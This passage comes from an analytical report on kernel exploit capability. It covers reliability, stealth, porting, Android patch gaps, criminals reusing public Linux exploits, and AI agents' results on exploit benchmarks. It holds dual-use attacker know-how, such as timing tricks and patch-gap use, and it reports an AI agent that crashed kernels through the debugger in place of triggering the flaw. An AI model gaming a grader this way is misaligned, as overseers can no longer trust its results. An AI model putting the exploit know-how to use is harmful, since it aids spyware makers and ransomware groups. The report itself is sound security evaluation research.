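| ExploitGym | One success, with resets allowed | None | One kernel build per task |
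| TyphoonPwn 2026, the contest Lee entered | One success in three tries | None | One known laptop and system |
| Android tests by Shehada and Qian | One success on a fresh virtual phone, then ten runs to measure reliability | None | Measured separately |

The kernelCTF reliability bonus is imperfect evidence that an exploit is reliable. Google allowed a reasonable number of repeat checks if an exploit fell short of 90%. It also gave the bonus automatically to valid submissions from before September 8, 2023, so the bonus is no evidence that those exploits were reliable.

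ExploitGym gave each AI system a single two-hour session per task. The system could reset the target after a crash, so it had many chances to get a fragile exploit to work once. TyphoonPwn was a little stricter, but contestants could debug their exploits between tries.

### How often kernel exploits work

Kernel exploits are often unreliable because the attacker shares the kernel's memory with every other program on the machine, and another program's data may fill a freed block of memory before the attacker's does. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Playing for K(H)eaps*, measured reliability using exploits for 17 real Linux flaws, running each version of each exploit 5,000 times on idle and busy virtual machines.

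The busy machines ran a web-server benchmark that used about 81% of their processor time. The benchmark raised background activity in one of the kernel's memory pools from about one operation per second on each processor to nearly 58,000. One exploit's success rate fell from 96% of runs on the idle machine to 0.3% on the busy one.

A better method of placing the attacker's data recovered most of the lost reliability. The exploit starts several processes that request memory at once, so one of them is more likely to get the freed space. Zeng and colleagues could apply this method to 16 of the 17 exploits. It raised the average success rate of those 16 from 53% to 88% on the idle machine and from 27% to 77% on the busy one.

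The team also interviewed 11 kernel exploitation experts, who had written an average of 24 complete exploits each. Seven believed that filling the gaps in a memory pool before the attack helps with all the common types of heap flaw. On idle machines, this technique helped with all five buffer overflows but made nine of the other 12 exploits less reliable, with one falling from 98% reliability to 0.1%. Experienced exploit writers can evidently be wrong about what makes an exploit reliable, so a record of captured flags is limited evidence that someone can make exploits reliable.

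These measurements used a 2018 version of Linux, so the percentages don't carry over to current kernels, but exploits probably still fail more often on a busy machine. *Take a Step Further* (2024) tested a newer technique that fills whole pages of memory. It often succeeded nearly 100% of the time on an idle system, but its success rate should also fall under extreme load. A test machine that runs little besides the exploit is close to idle, while someone's phone may be downloading messages and playing music.

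Exploits written by AI can be fairly reliable. Shehada and Qian ran each of their agents' 17 Android exploits ten times on freshly started virtual phones, and 143 of the 170 runs succeeded (84%). Seven exploits worked every time. These either didn't depend on winning a race condition or checked the state of memory before doing anything irreversible, which let them retry safely. The two least reliable exploits succeeded in only three runs and one run.

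Ten runs give only a rough measure of an exploit's reliability. An exploit that succeeds in nine of ten runs could have a true success rate anywhere from 60% to 98%. To be 95% confident that an exploit fails less than 1% of the time, a spyware company would need about 300 successes in a row. A chain of three exploits that each work 90% of the time works only 73% of the time.

### Traces left behind

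An exploit that corrupts kernel memory may crash the machine minutes later, when the kernel uses the damaged data. Attackers who want to listen to someone's calls for weeks have to repair the damage or avoid causing it. Only four of the 17 Android exploits repaired the kernel's data or arranged memory so that the damage would be harmless.

In the agents' attempt at the kernelCTF flaw Bad Epoll, their app got root and switched off SELinux, but it had damaged the kernel so badly that later requests hung. The agents ran out of budget before the app could read the secret file that would have proved its success. That test of root access exposed the problem, but the benchmark in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* stops at primitives, so an exploit could probably pass even if it would have crashed the machine soon afterwards.

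The Android tests rewarded conspicuous behaviour in one respect. An exploit had to switch off SELinux's rules for the whole phone, whereas a spy would probably exempt only the spyware from them.

Another of the agents' exploits depended on winning a race, and each win made the kernel write a warning to its log. Android doesn't let apps read that log, so the exploit detected wins by timing its own requests. A request normally took about 1 millisecond, but it took about 10 when the kernel had to write the warning. The warning could also help an investigator who later examined the log.

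Real attackers leave traces too. The 2020 Samsung attackers triggered a kernel warning, and Amnesty International used phone logs to time the Belgrade break-in to the minute. Police who already hold the phone may care less about stealth than a spy attacking over the internet.

Without changing the kernel exploit, attackers can also limit what investigators recover. Several of the Android attacks, for example, used one-time links, which may deliver nothing to someone who opens them later. No kernel benchmark tests this part of an attack, and an AI system that is good at memory corruption may add little to it.

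### Moving an exploit to another kernel

Wang and colleagues explain that an exploit may need a different strategy when the kernel's version or build settings change. An object may change size and move to another memory pool, or the kernel may lack a feature that the exploit used to place its data. Attackers can deal with this by keeping several exploits, as the separate chains for Mali and Qualcomm phones suggest.

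Bounty researchers sometimes work on portability too. In *OtterRoot*, Pinto describes a "universal" exploit for a known flaw in Linux's firewall code. Pinto wanted to submit an exploit to kernelCTF and to find out whether someone could always have a working exploit by watching for new fixes and moving from one recently patched flaw to the next. An attacker who does this needs each exploit to work on many systems, but not for long.

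The best evidence on AI's ability to port exploits comes from Shehada and Qian, who asked their agents to port each of the 17 Android exploits to two other kernel builds, a newer one from the same branch of Android's kernel and one from a neighbouring branch. All 34 attempts succeeded, at a median cost of $11.59 on the same branch and $32.51 on the neighbouring one.

Porting costs varied widely. One exploit needed no code changes and cost less than $2 to port. Another cost $838 because the agents had to redesign the part that forged scheduling data, which the older kernel lacked. Luck also mattered, as both attempts for one flaw happened to target the same kernel, yet one cost nearly three times as much as the other.

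Porting an exploit to a neighbouring kernel branch cost $183 on average. At that price, supporting 100 kernel builds would cost about $18,000, which is probably little for a company that sells spyware to governments. The real cost could be higher, because the agents worked on builds of Google's common Android kernel, without phone makers' changes, and had each kernel's source code and a virtual phone to practise on. A port counted as a success if the exploit worked once on the new kernel, so the results don't show how reliable the exploits were there.

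Moving exploits from virtual to real phones was less predictable. The agents succeeded in 12 of 14 trials on Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones. Both failures involved an exploit that had worked in all ten runs on a virtual phone. It also worked on a Pixel 10, but the timing was different on a Pixel 9, and the agents couldn't get it to work there from an ordinary app. Another exploit, which had worked in only one of ten runs on a virtual phone, worked on both models. Two exploits are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that an exploit will be as reliable on a real phone as on a virtual one.

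Even on the same device, where an exploit is launched from can affect whether it works. For one flaw, the agents wrote a program that got root when they launched it from a developer's command line. When they packaged it as an app, the memory layout changed and it stopped working. A kernelCTF exploit that starts from a command line could have the same problem on a phone.

### Attackers who don't need polish, and AI that can add it

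Many criminals can tolerate crashes. A criminal with ordinary accounts on 1,000 vulnerable servers could expect to take over about 200 of them with the exploit that succeeds 20% of the time, and might not care if the other 800 crashed. Exploits for some flaws, such as Copy Fail, succeed nearly every time without extra work to make them reliable. A typical bounty exploit may already be good enough for these criminals, and the gap between a test and an attack is much smaller for them than for a spyware company.

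Polishing an exploit may also be easier to automate than inventing one. An AI system can run an exploit hundreds of times, count the failures, and adjust the timing or memory use until the count falls. Five of the 17 Android exploits initially worked less than 80% of the time. Shehada and Qian told the agents to make them more reliable, without saying how, and three of the five reached at least 80%. This work cost $606, compared with about $6,500 to develop all 17 exploits. One exploit improved from four successes in ten runs to ten for $7.76. Another still worked only three times in ten after $305 of work.

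However, these five had already passed a full test. The agents never produced a verified exploit for 21 flaws, often because they got stuck on polishing. They ran out of budget on 16 of them. In most of those 16, they had built part of an attack but couldn't make it work without debugging tools that a real attacker wouldn't have on the victim's phone. In two cases, they had a working exploit but couldn't get it to succeed on a freshly started phone. Larger budgets might have solved some of these problems.

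Lee also had mixed results with AI. It helped Lee cut the time needed to win the race from more than 15 minutes to about 5 seconds, but Lee found that it had clear blind spots and that human judgement was still crucial for fine-tuning.

Stealth is probably the hardest of the three demands to automate. An AI system can easily count crashes, but it can't easily measure whether an unknown investigator would notice an attack. Attackers could give it copies of investigators' tools, which would help it avoid the traces those tools detect, but not other traces.

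AI could also make stealth and reliability less important by making flaws cheaper to replace. Kovacs reports that OpenAI's run on Linux cost roughly $1,280 per flaw. If a spyware company could replace an exposed flaw at that price, it would lose much less when a crash gave one away, although the crash could still warn the target. But OpenAI hasn't released the model it used, and a flaw that is exploitable on a Linux server may not be exploitable from an Android app. Shehada and Qian used a publicly available model and spent $1,692 per verified Android exploit, including failed attempts, but all their exploits used flaws that Linux developers had already fixed.

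## Known flaws on phones that have not been patched

The 17 flaws that Shehada and Qian's agents exploited have fixes in the Linux code, but a fix protects a phone only after the owner installs an update containing it, which can take months. During this "patch gap", anyone can read the fix to learn where the flaw is and attack phones that still have it.

### How a fix reaches a phone

Linux developers add a fix to the main code and then copy it to the long-term support versions. Google merges those versions into its common Android kernel and creates dated release branches from it. Phone makers build their updates from these branches, and in some regions a mobile carrier has to approve each update before owners can install it. A driver fix usually starts with the chip maker and then goes to the phone makers.

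Google can't send most fixes to phones itself. Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android phones safer by switching to ‘risk-based’ security* (2025) explains that the company can update some parts of Android directly through Google Play, but phone makers have to deliver the rest. Many phone makers promise updates for their cheaper phones only every two or three months.

Even a phone that gets regular kernel updates can miss a fix. Shehada and Qian found that phones tend to stay on one dated release branch, which receives only selected fixes. For one flaw they studied, a branch with the fix was available from July 1, 2026. The Pixel 10 was still on an older, vulnerable branch on September 15, after three firmware releases and two kernel updates.

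### How long phones stay exposed

*Mind the Gap*, which Beer wrote for Project Zero in 2022, describes five exploitable flaws that Jann Horn found in Arm's Mali graphics driver within three weeks. Arm fixed them in July and August of that year and published the corrected code, and Project Zero had released the details by mid-September. When the team later checked its own phones with Mali chips, all of them were still vulnerable. SecurityWeek's *Project Zero Flags ‘Patch Gap’ Problems on Android* reports that Google then promised the fix "in the coming weeks" and said it would require phone makers to include it.

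That spot check covered a few phones. In 2024, Maar and colleagues did a much larger check of drivers other than graphics drivers. They searched public code repositories and bug reports for security fixes and found 50 flaws in seven drivers that apps can reach. For 21 of these flaws, they could tell from a phone's compiled driver whether it contained the fix, because the fix either added recognisable names or messages or changed the driver's logic.

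They then examined the newest firmware they could get for each of 131 phone models, counting only flaws that were public before that firmware came out. Of these models, 59.1% had at least one highly critical flaw, meaning a use-after-free or a write outside a buffer. Including less serious flaws raised the figure only to 61.4%.

Maar and colleagues describe the 59% as devices that attackers can exploit, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. They triggered five of the flaws on one real phone and didn't build a complete exploit for any of them. But they left out graphics drivers and 29 of the 50 flaws they had found, so the share of phones with a serious known driver flaw could be higher than 59%.

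The delays depended heavily on the chip. Fixes for use-after-free flaws took at least 4.5 months on average to reach phones with Qualcomm chips and at least 8.5 months to reach those with MediaTek chips. Xiaomi rarely fixed the flaws on phones it had already sold, but it often shipped newer models with a corrected driver.

Project Zero gives exact dates for the two flaws in its Pixel 9 exploit chain:

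| | Audio decoder | BigWave kernel driver |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | June 26, 2025 | June 20, 2025 |
| Made public | October 15, 2025 | September 19, 2025 |
| Fixed on Pixel phones | January 5, 2026 | January 6, 2026 |
| Days from report to Pixel fix | 193 | 200 |
| Days public before Pixel fix | 82 | 109 |

The decoder flaw affected many brands. Samsung was the first phone maker to fix it, after 139 days, and Google took 54 days longer. The best-known figures from this case, 139 and 82 days, both refer to the decoder flaw. The kernel flaw was public for almost four weeks longer than the decoder flaw.

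Google initially rated both flaws "Moderate", which may have contributed to the delay. The decoder flaw gave an attacker control of only a restricted process, and the driver flaw required an attacker to control such a process first. Each seemed less urgent on its own, but together they were enough to take over the phone.

Shehada and Qian measured patch delays for the 17 upstream flaws their agents had exploited. Fixes that reached Google's release branches took a median of 21.5 days, but including branches that never received a fix or were still waiting for one raises the median to at least 71 days. Fixes took a median of 181 days to reach Pixel phones, based on only eight combinations of flaw and phone model. Another nine combinations were still unpatched, half of them after at least 154 days. Most of the delay came after Google had a corrected kernel available for its phones.

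Publicity may speed up a fix, but not enough to prevent attacks. A public account of how to exploit GhostLock on Android appeared 62 days before Pixels received the fix. Another flaw was still present in the newest Pixel firmware that Shehada and Qian examined, 44 days after a researcher published an exploit for it that worked on the Pixel 10 Pro. An attacker wouldn't have needed to write an exploit from scratch for either flaw.

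With delays this long, the periods when known flaws remain unpatched overlap. If an attacker can exploit one newly fixed flaw every two months and each stays unpatched on phones for six months, the attacker has an average of three working exploits at a time. The 17 flaws became public over 33 months, or about one every two months, although not all of them affected every Pixel. In the study, 64.1% of Pixel firmware images contained at least one of the 17 that was already public on the day Google released the image. Pinto's idea of moving from one recently patched flaw to the next would therefore work on Pixels much of the time, even without driver flaws.

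### Android's new patch schedule

Google changed its patch schedule in 2025. It used to give phone makers about 30 days' private notice of the fixes in each monthly bulletin. According to Android Authority, the monthly bulletins now cover only flaws that Google considers high-risk, such as those attackers are already exploiting. Most other fixes wait for larger bulletins in March, June, September and December. Phone makers therefore have fewer fixes to test each month, which might lead some to update more phones.

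The number of fixes still varies widely from month to month. *2026年10月のAndroidセキュリティ情報が公開* (窓の杜, 2026), a Japanese news report, lists 180 in September 2026 and 25 in October. That fits the quarterly pattern, but *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports more than 200 in November, when the bulletin should have been small.

Phone makers also learn about many fixes before the bulletin comes out. *Query on CVEs*, a discussion on the forum of GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, puts the notice period at up to three months. Makers can install the fixes on their phones without waiting for the bulletin, as the Android Enterprise Community explains. This protects the customers of makers that act quickly, but it could expose everyone else for longer, because an attacker can compare a phone's software before and after an update, work out what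 changed, and attack other brands that haven't updated. GrapheneOS says people in its community have already reverse engineered fixes from updates. The fixes could also leak, since tens of thousands of engineers at dozens of companies have access to them.

Older phones may be worse off. CyberInsider's *GrapheneOS says Google will cut security backports for older Android releases* covers a claim that when Google finds flaws itself, it now copies far fewer of the fixes to older versions of Android. Google hasn't confirmed the claim, but if it is true, a phone could show a recent security patch date and still lack those fixes.

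Nobody seems to have measured whether the new schedule has lengthened or shortened the patch gap. The longer secrecy probably matters less for the kernel than for the rest of Android, because Linux developers publish upstream fixes without waiting for Google's bulletin. Qualcomm also publishes the code of some of its drivers. Once a flaw is in a bulletin, the Android Open Source Project (2026) links to the public code change if there is one, so an attacker can easily find the fix.

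### Attackers who use known flaws

Pu and colleagues note that attackers have exploited flaws in real attacks after upstream developers had fixed them but before the fixes reached users. Several of the spyware attacks on Android fit this description:

| Attack | Kernel code at fault | Fix first public | Age of the fix when used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome, November 2022 | Arm graphics driver | August 2022 | About 3 months |
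| Samsung browser, December 2022 | Arm graphics driver | January 2022 | About 11 months |
| Samsung browser, December 2022 | Upstream sound code | March 2021, for half of the flaw | About 21 months |
| Cellebrite, December 2024 | Upstream USB drivers | November 2024 | About 1 month |

The undated attack that used CVE-2023-33106 may also belong here.

An old fix doesn't prove that the attackers learned about the flaw from it. Amnesty found traces of the Cellebrite exploit in mid-2024, before the fix existed. Attackers had already used the Arm flaw from January 2022 against the Pixel 6, so the December attackers might have bought or reused an existing exploit. Beer heard from several sources that some of the Mali flaws Horn reported matched ones already for sale. Spyware companies may often have an exploit before the fix comes out and keep using it while it works.

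There is some evidence that attackers study fixes. Beer cites Maddie Stone's finding that about half of the zero-days detected in the first half of 2022, across all platforms, were variants of already patched flaws. Reading an old fix is an obvious way to find a variant. None of the attacks in the table shows a spyware company building an Android kernel exploit from a published fix, but it would be surprising if none had tried, given how long fixes take to reach phones.

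### How close this comes to bounty work

An attacker who starts from a published fix does much the same work as a researcher who enters an n-day in kernelCTF. Both have to work out what flaw the fix corrects, trigger it on an unpatched kernel, and turn it into an exploit. Bounty exploits therefore represent the skill of these attackers better than that of attackers who find their own zero-days.

Some flaws exploited in kernelCTF can also be exploited on Android. Shehada and Qian's agents could trigger 38 upstream flaws from an Android app. Ten of these flaws already had public exploits, and researchers had exploited at least four of those ten in kernelCTF. The agents produced verified Android exploits for two of those four, GhostLock and a 2024 flaw, without access to the published exploits.

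Phone attackers also have more time to use an n-day. A kernelCTF researcher has only a few weeks, but an attacker who targets Pixels may have about six months. AI agents can now build some n-day exploits in less than a day.

Someone who can learn from an upstream fix can probably learn from a driver fix too. The driver fixes were not especially hard to find, since a keyword search of public code changes, followed by manual checks, turned up 45 of the 50 flaws in Maar and colleagues' study. Exploiting a driver flaw also requires knowledge of the driver, which kernelCTF doesn't test.

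Maar and colleagues found no matching public repository for several drivers, including those for Samsung's AI chip and camera, so they couldn't look for fixes in the source code. An attacker would have to compare compiled versions of these drivers, which is slower and takes a different skill. Attackers may also have to examine compiled code to find out whether a particular phone has a fix. Researchers in kernelCTF don't have to do this because Google gives them the exact kernel version.

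Attackers who target drivers generally need real phones for testing, but perhaps only a few. Maar and colleagues were able to test drivers from 13 phone models by three makers on a single modified Galaxy S23 because all 13 used the same chip. A program that triggered a flaw in one maker's driver could often do the same in another's. But one of the five flaws took more than 12 hours to trigger, which would make it a poor choice for most spyware.

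The need for physical phones hinders large-scale testing of AI systems more than it hinders a spyware company, which can easily afford them. Shehada and Qian tried only nine of their 17 exploits on physical phones because someone had to reinstall the vulnerable firmware and recover the phones by hand.

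## Criminals' use of public Linux kernel exploits

Researchers often publish exploits for known flaws, and kernelCTF requires its winners to do so, so attackers don't always have to work out an exploit from the fix. Attackers have since exploited some of the same flaws on Linux servers. Some of them were probably running the researchers' code, which makes this the strongest evidence that bounty exploits represent real attacker capability.

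### Three bounty flaws that attackers exploited

The oldest of the three is CVE-2021-22555, a flaw in Linux's firewall code that let a program write a few zero bytes outside a buffer. The security company Binary Defense reports that Andy Nguyen, an engineer at Google, told the kernel's developers about it in April 2021 and withheld the exploit until July 7 to give people time to patch. Nguyen's container escape in kCTF, kernelCTF's predecessor, earned $10,000 for charity, which Google promised to double (corbet, 2021, *Nguyen*).

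Getting root from such a small write was difficult, but anyone could then download the finished exploit. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2021-22555* lists 16 public exploits for the flaw. One is a module for Metasploit, a popular attack toolkit whose users can run an exploit without understanding it. NVD's *CVE-2021-22555*, the US government's record of the flaw, shows that CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog on October 6, 2025. CISA's entry, as reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), lists ransomware use as "Unknown". Nobody has publicly named an attacker who used the flaw.

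More is known about CVE-2022-0185, a buffer overflow in the code that handles filesystem settings. The online profile *CVE-2022-0185* dates the fix to January 18, 2022, and the public exploit to a week later. The exploit broke out of a kCTF container, and Google paid $31,337 for it. The reward could have been $50,337, but a researcher at STAR Labs had independently found the same flaw. If two bounty researchers found it at about the same time, an attacker could have too.

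The flaw was especially useful against containers, because by default Kubernetes didn't stop them from creating user namespaces. CrowdStrike's *CVE-2022-0185* warned that on poorly protected containers even a novice had a good chance of getting the administrator powers the exploit needs, and that exploiting the flaw was then relatively easy.

Google's security firm Mandiant had already linked this flaw to an attacker, UNC5174, when CISA listed it on August 21, 2024. *Bringing Access Back* (Raggi, Aprahamian and colleagues, 2024) describes UNC5174 as a former member of Chinese hacktivist groups who appears to break into networks as a contractor for China's Ministry of State Security. UNC5174 tried to sell access to equipment belonging to US defence contractors and to British government bodies. Mandiant saw UNC5174 exploit five flaws between October 2023 and February 2024, at least 20 months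 after the kernel exploit became public.

The kernel flaw probably played a small part in these break-ins. The other four flaws were in products that attackers can reach over a network, and the one in F5's BIG-IP appliances already lets an outsider run commands as root. Raggi and colleagues don't say where UNC5174 used the kernel flaw or whether it was necessary.

CVE-2024-1086, also in the firewall code, has the clearest timeline. pwning.tech's *Flipping Pages* (2024) presents an exploit that succeeded in 93% to 99% of runs on hardened kernels such as kernelCTF's mitigation target. It's less clear whether Google accepted it as a submission. The exploit became public on March 26. About three weeks later, in mid-April, CrowdStrike saw two unknown attackers try to use the flaw, and it says its software blocked the exploit. CISA listed the flaw as exploited on May 30.

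Ransomware groups have used it too. ThaiCERT's *CISA Warns of Critical Linux Kernel Vulnerability Exploited by Ransomware Gangs* (2025) reported CISA's confirmation that November, 21 months after the fix. GCVE shows the ransomware field in CISA's entry as "Known". SC Media's *Ransomware intrusions with old Linux kernel bug reemerge* notes that CISA gave no further details, so outsiders can't tell which groups were responsible, how many attacks there were, or whether the kernel exploit made a difference to any of them.

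At least four flaws in the KEV catalog, including the encryption flaw CVE-2025-39682, have a documented link to Google's program. That is a small fraction of the exploits the program has collected, although attackers have probably used others without being recorded.

### Copy Fail and its predecessors

Copy Fail was usable without a bounty researcher's work. Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* gives the timeline. Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found the flaw with help from Xint Code, Theori's AI-assisted scanning tool, and reported it on March 23, 2026. Kernel developers fixed it in the main Linux code on April 1. Theori disclosed the flaw and released a working exploit on April 29, and CISA listed the flaw two days later.

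When Tenable checked six Linux distributions on April 30, only Arch Linux had finished patching Copy Fail. Ubuntu, SUSE and Red Hat were still working on it, and Debian and Amazon Linux were vulnerable. Many administrators therefore had to deal with a public exploit before they had a fix to install. CyberScoop's *‘Copy Fail’ is a real Linux security crisis wrapped in AI slop* reports that the major distributions had issued patches before the disclosure, but Tenable's results suggest otherwise.

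The flaw came from a shortcut that developers added in 2017 to speed up encryption. The kernel began writing its output over the memory that held the input. This is safe if that memory belongs to the program that made the request, but it could instead be the kernel's own copy of a file that the program was allowed to read but not change.

The kernel locates and changes that copy while handling an ordinary request, so the attacker doesn't have to work out where anything is in memory or time a second request. The developers fixed the flaw by removing the shortcut.

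Two older flaws had much the same effect. Dirty Cow, from 2016, relied on a race condition, so an attempt could fail. Dirty Pipe, from 2022, arose because the kernel didn't reset a setting when it reused a record. It was easier to exploit than Dirty Cow but limited which parts of a file an attacker could change. CISA listed both in spring 2022.

Attackers have also used other kinds of logic flaw. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore warns in *High-Severity Vulnerability in Linux Kernel* that they are exploiting CVE-2022-0492, which can let an attacker escape from a container because the code that divides a machine's resources between groups of programs doesn't check permissions properly.

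Early reports of Copy Fail's abuse were sparse. On May 1, Microsoft (2026) described exploitation as limited and mostly people testing the public exploit, but expected attackers to use it more over the next few days. NHS England judged further exploitation "highly likely" in its May 5 alert, *Active Exploitation of Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel* (2026). According to the security company DeepStrike, CISA's entry doesn't identify an attacker or give a number of victims. Researchers told CyberScoop that they didn't yet know how many organisations the flaw had affected.

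Microsoft describes a possible attack in which the attacker gets into a web server's container or a machine that builds software, checks the kernel's version, which any program can read, and runs the script. Restarting the machine afterwards restores the altered file, which also removes evidence.

| Flaw | Link to Google's program | Exploit public | CISA listing | Time between | Known users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
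| CVE-2021-22555 | Rewarded | July 7, 2021 | October 6, 2025 | 4 years 3 months | None named |
| CVE-2022-0185 | Rewarded | January 25, 2022 | August 21, 2024 | 2 years 7 months | UNC5174 |
| CVE-2024-1086 | Worked on a kernelCTF target | March 26, 2024 | May 30, 2024 | 2 months | Two unknown attackers, ransomware groups |
| Copy Fail | None known | April 29, 2026 | May 1, 2026 | 2 days | None named |

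The delays get shorter from row to row, but four flaws are too few to show a trend. A listing can also come long after the first attack, as with CVE-2022-0185, which UNC5174 used at least six months before CISA listed it.

### How much the attackers did themselves

None of the reports on these flaws describes a criminal writing a Linux kernel exploit from scratch. The reports rarely identify the code the attackers ran, so the evidence that they copied public exploits is mostly timing and the attackers' other habits.

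The timing most strongly suggests that attackers relied on a public exploit in the case of CVE-2024-1086. They could have used the fix to develop their own exploit during the eight weeks before the public one came out, but the first attempts CrowdStrike reported came afterwards. Someone might have exploited the vulnerability earlier without being caught, but the simplest explanation is that the attackers were waiting for someone else to do the hard work of writing an exploit.

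UNC5174 could write software, or had access to people who could. Mandiant found a new program for downloading further malware onto Linux machines. But much of the rest of the toolkit was public, including Metasploit and the system for controlling hacked machines. UNC5174 also used published research quickly, creating an account on an F5 appliance two days after researchers described the flaw. In another intrusion, UNC5174 said it had used a public exploit. The kernel exploit was probably public too, although Raggi and colleagues don't confirm this.

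After breaking into the F5 appliance, UNC5174 tried to fix the vulnerability with F5's own repair script. Mandiant thinks this was to keep other attackers out, which makes sense if UNC5174 expected many of them to have the same exploit.

CrowdStrike tested the public exploit for CVE-2024-1086 and got root, but the machine became unstable after the tester closed the root session, and eventually crashed. CrowdStrike thought a more sophisticated attacker could almost certainly prevent the crash. Nobody has reported that the ransomware groups changed the public code to do so, and they may not have needed to, since they could encrypt the victim's files before closing the session.

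People adapted Copy Fail much more visibly. Caitlin Condon of the security company VulnCheck told CyberScoop that hundreds of further exploits had appeared within five days. Most seemed to be AI-made copies that added only a banner or different colours, and many others translated the original into another programming language. The people who posted them weren't necessarily attackers. Translating an exploit takes no understanding of the kernel. The translation could still help an attacker, for example by running on a machine that lacks the original's language or by evading a security tool that recognises the original.

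Adapting an exploit for a new flaw takes more skill, though sometimes not much more work. khoatran107 changed an exploit for one encryption flaw "a little bit" to exploit a closely related one, CVE-2025-39682, and the new version succeeded in 79 of 100 runs on kernelCTF's mitigation target. When CISA listed CVE-2025-39682 in September 2026, The Hacker News found no details of how attackers were using it. The attackers could have run a public exploit, modified one or written their own.

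Many criminals can also manage without a kernel exploit. Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks cyber threats, found that ransomware operators in the first half of 2026 still relied on established methods, such as tricking people into running malicious commands, breaking in through internet-facing applications, and misusing legitimate software. Cryptominers, which use other people's machines to earn cryptocurrency, can run and make money from an ordinary account, although root access helps their operators hide the mining program and remove rivals' miners. These criminals have much more reason to try a free kernel exploit than to spend weeks developing one.

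Defenders can study public exploits too. CrowdStrike blocked both attempts it saw in April 2024, and by May 1, 2026, Microsoft's security software had detection rules for Copy Fail exploits. But a criminal who tries thousands of servers can accept being blocked on the well-defended ones.

### What makes an exploit worth reusing

Attackers seem to want exploits that are simple to run, whether or not the underlying flaw is simple. Copy Fail, Dirty Pipe and similar flaws are simple, but the three bounty flaws all involve memory corruption and were hard to exploit. The exploit for CVE-2024-1086 relied on techniques that were new when it came out. Publication can make a difficult exploit like this nearly as easy to run as Copy Fail.

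Criminals also benefit from flaws that affect many machines. CVE-2021-22555 had been in Linux for about 15 years when Nguyen published the exploit. The faulty code behind CVE-2024-1086 dates from 2014, and Debian and Ubuntu let ordinary users reach it by default. Criminals with an exploit for an old, widespread flaw will keep finding unpatched servers for years.

kernelCTF doesn't pay more for any of this. On the LTS target, a flaw that exists only in the newest kernel earns as much as one that has been in every kernel for 15 years. Google does pay extra for new techniques, but a criminal doesn't need one if an old one works. A benchmark based on the hardest submissions therefore tests a skill that these criminals have mostly managed without.

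Criminals who attack servers therefore already had this capability before AI systems could write kernel exploits. An AI system that could write Nguyen's exploit in 2021 would have added little to it, except where the public version needed changes to work on a particular machine.

AI could still make a large difference to these criminals, even if they never use it, by increasing the number of exploits that researchers publish. An AI-assisted tool helped to find Copy Fail, for example, and Condon described even the original exploit as AI-made. Other researchers are publishing quickly. The Hacker News reports that Asim Manizada, who had disclosed OVSwrap in July 2026, disclosed four more local privilege escalation flaws in September.

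Defenders are under pressure to patch faster. CISA gave federal agencies 21 days to deal with CVE-2024-1086, 14 days for Copy Fail, and three days for the flaws it listed in September 2026. Shorter deadlines don't help when no patch is available. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six more Linux flaws became public in October, one with a working root exploit before developers had merged a fix.

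## What AI systems have done on bounty-derived kernel tasks

In 2026 researchers tested AI systems on different stages of exploiting known kernel flaws, mostly from kernelCTF and similar collections. The best scores range from 4% to 92%, and much of the difference comes from where each test starts and stops.

Pu and colleagues built K-Repro, a system for testing whether AI agents could trigger a flaw after reading its fix. In KEX-bench, the benchmark from *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, agents must produce a single primitive. In ExploitGym, they are given the trigger and must gain full control. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave AI systems only what Microsoft publishes on the day of a fix and asked them to gain full control of Windows.

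| Test | AI system starts from | It has to produce | Defences | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-Repro, February 2026 | Linux fix | A crash | Matter little for a crash | 56 of 100 in one run |
| ExploitGym, May 2026 | Linux crash | Full control | Off | 22 of 193 |
| ExploitGym, May 2026 | Linux crash | Full control | On | 8 of those 22 |
| Windows fixes, June 2026 | Windows fix | Full control | On | 8 of 21 in three tries each |
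| KEX-bench, September 2026 | Linux fix | One primitive | Some tasks require defeating KASLR | 14 of 25 |
| KEX-bench, September 2026 | Linux fix and sample trigger | One primitive | Some tasks require defeating KASLR | 23 of 25 |
| KEX-bench, September 2026 | Windows fix | A chosen write to kernel memory | Programs can look up kernel addresses | 1 of 20, or 8 of 20 with a sample trigger |

### From a fix to a crash

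K-Repro takes the code change that fixed a flaw and builds the kernel as it was just before that change. An AI agent then has to write a program that crashes this kernel. The agent can read the source code, restart the virtual machine and pause the kernel to inspect its memory, but it can't search the internet.

A crash shows that the agent understood the flaw well enough to trigger it, but not that the agent could do anything useful with it. Pu and colleagues also made crashes easier to get by building each kernel with a checker that detects memory errors as soon as they happen. A program that crashes one of these kernels might have no visible effect on an ordinary one.

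Using OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent triggered 56 of 100 kernelCTF flaws in one run and 52 in a second. It triggered 18 flaws in only one of the two runs. Further attempts at the remaining failures brought the total to 64. An attempt took 19 minutes and cost $4 on average. The longest failed attempt ended after 71 minutes, so the ten-hour limit did not cause the failures.

The agent had the most difficulty with flaws that depended on a race condition, triggering 7 of 24 in the first run, compared with 49 of the other 76. Among the flaws without a race, it triggered 13 of 15 that involved reading or writing outside a buffer, but only 36 of 60 that involved using freed memory or freeing it twice. Including those with a race, these memory-lifetime flaws made up 82 of the 100 cases, so kernelCTF's mix of flaws is fairly hard for this kind of agent.

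When the agent failed, it had usually gotten the kernel to run the relevant code but couldn't produce the conditions that made the code go wrong. The agent set debugger breakpoints in 29 of the 44 failures, and in each of those the kernel reached at least one. An attacker on a phone can fail earlier, as Shehada and Qian's agents often did when an app lacked the permissions to trigger a flaw.

Four times, the agent crashed the kernel without triggering the flaw by using the debugger to alter the kernel's memory or call its functions directly. Pu and colleagues found these cases by reading the records of successful runs and counted them as failures. A grader that checked only for a crash would have missed them.

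### From a crash to a primitive

KEX-bench has 25 Linux tasks based on 20 flaws. Some of the material comes from the Google repository that also holds kernelCTF submissions. The goal of each task is one of four primitives: finding the kernel's address, reading a particular object in the kernel heap, overwriting such an object, or making the kernel jump to a chosen address.

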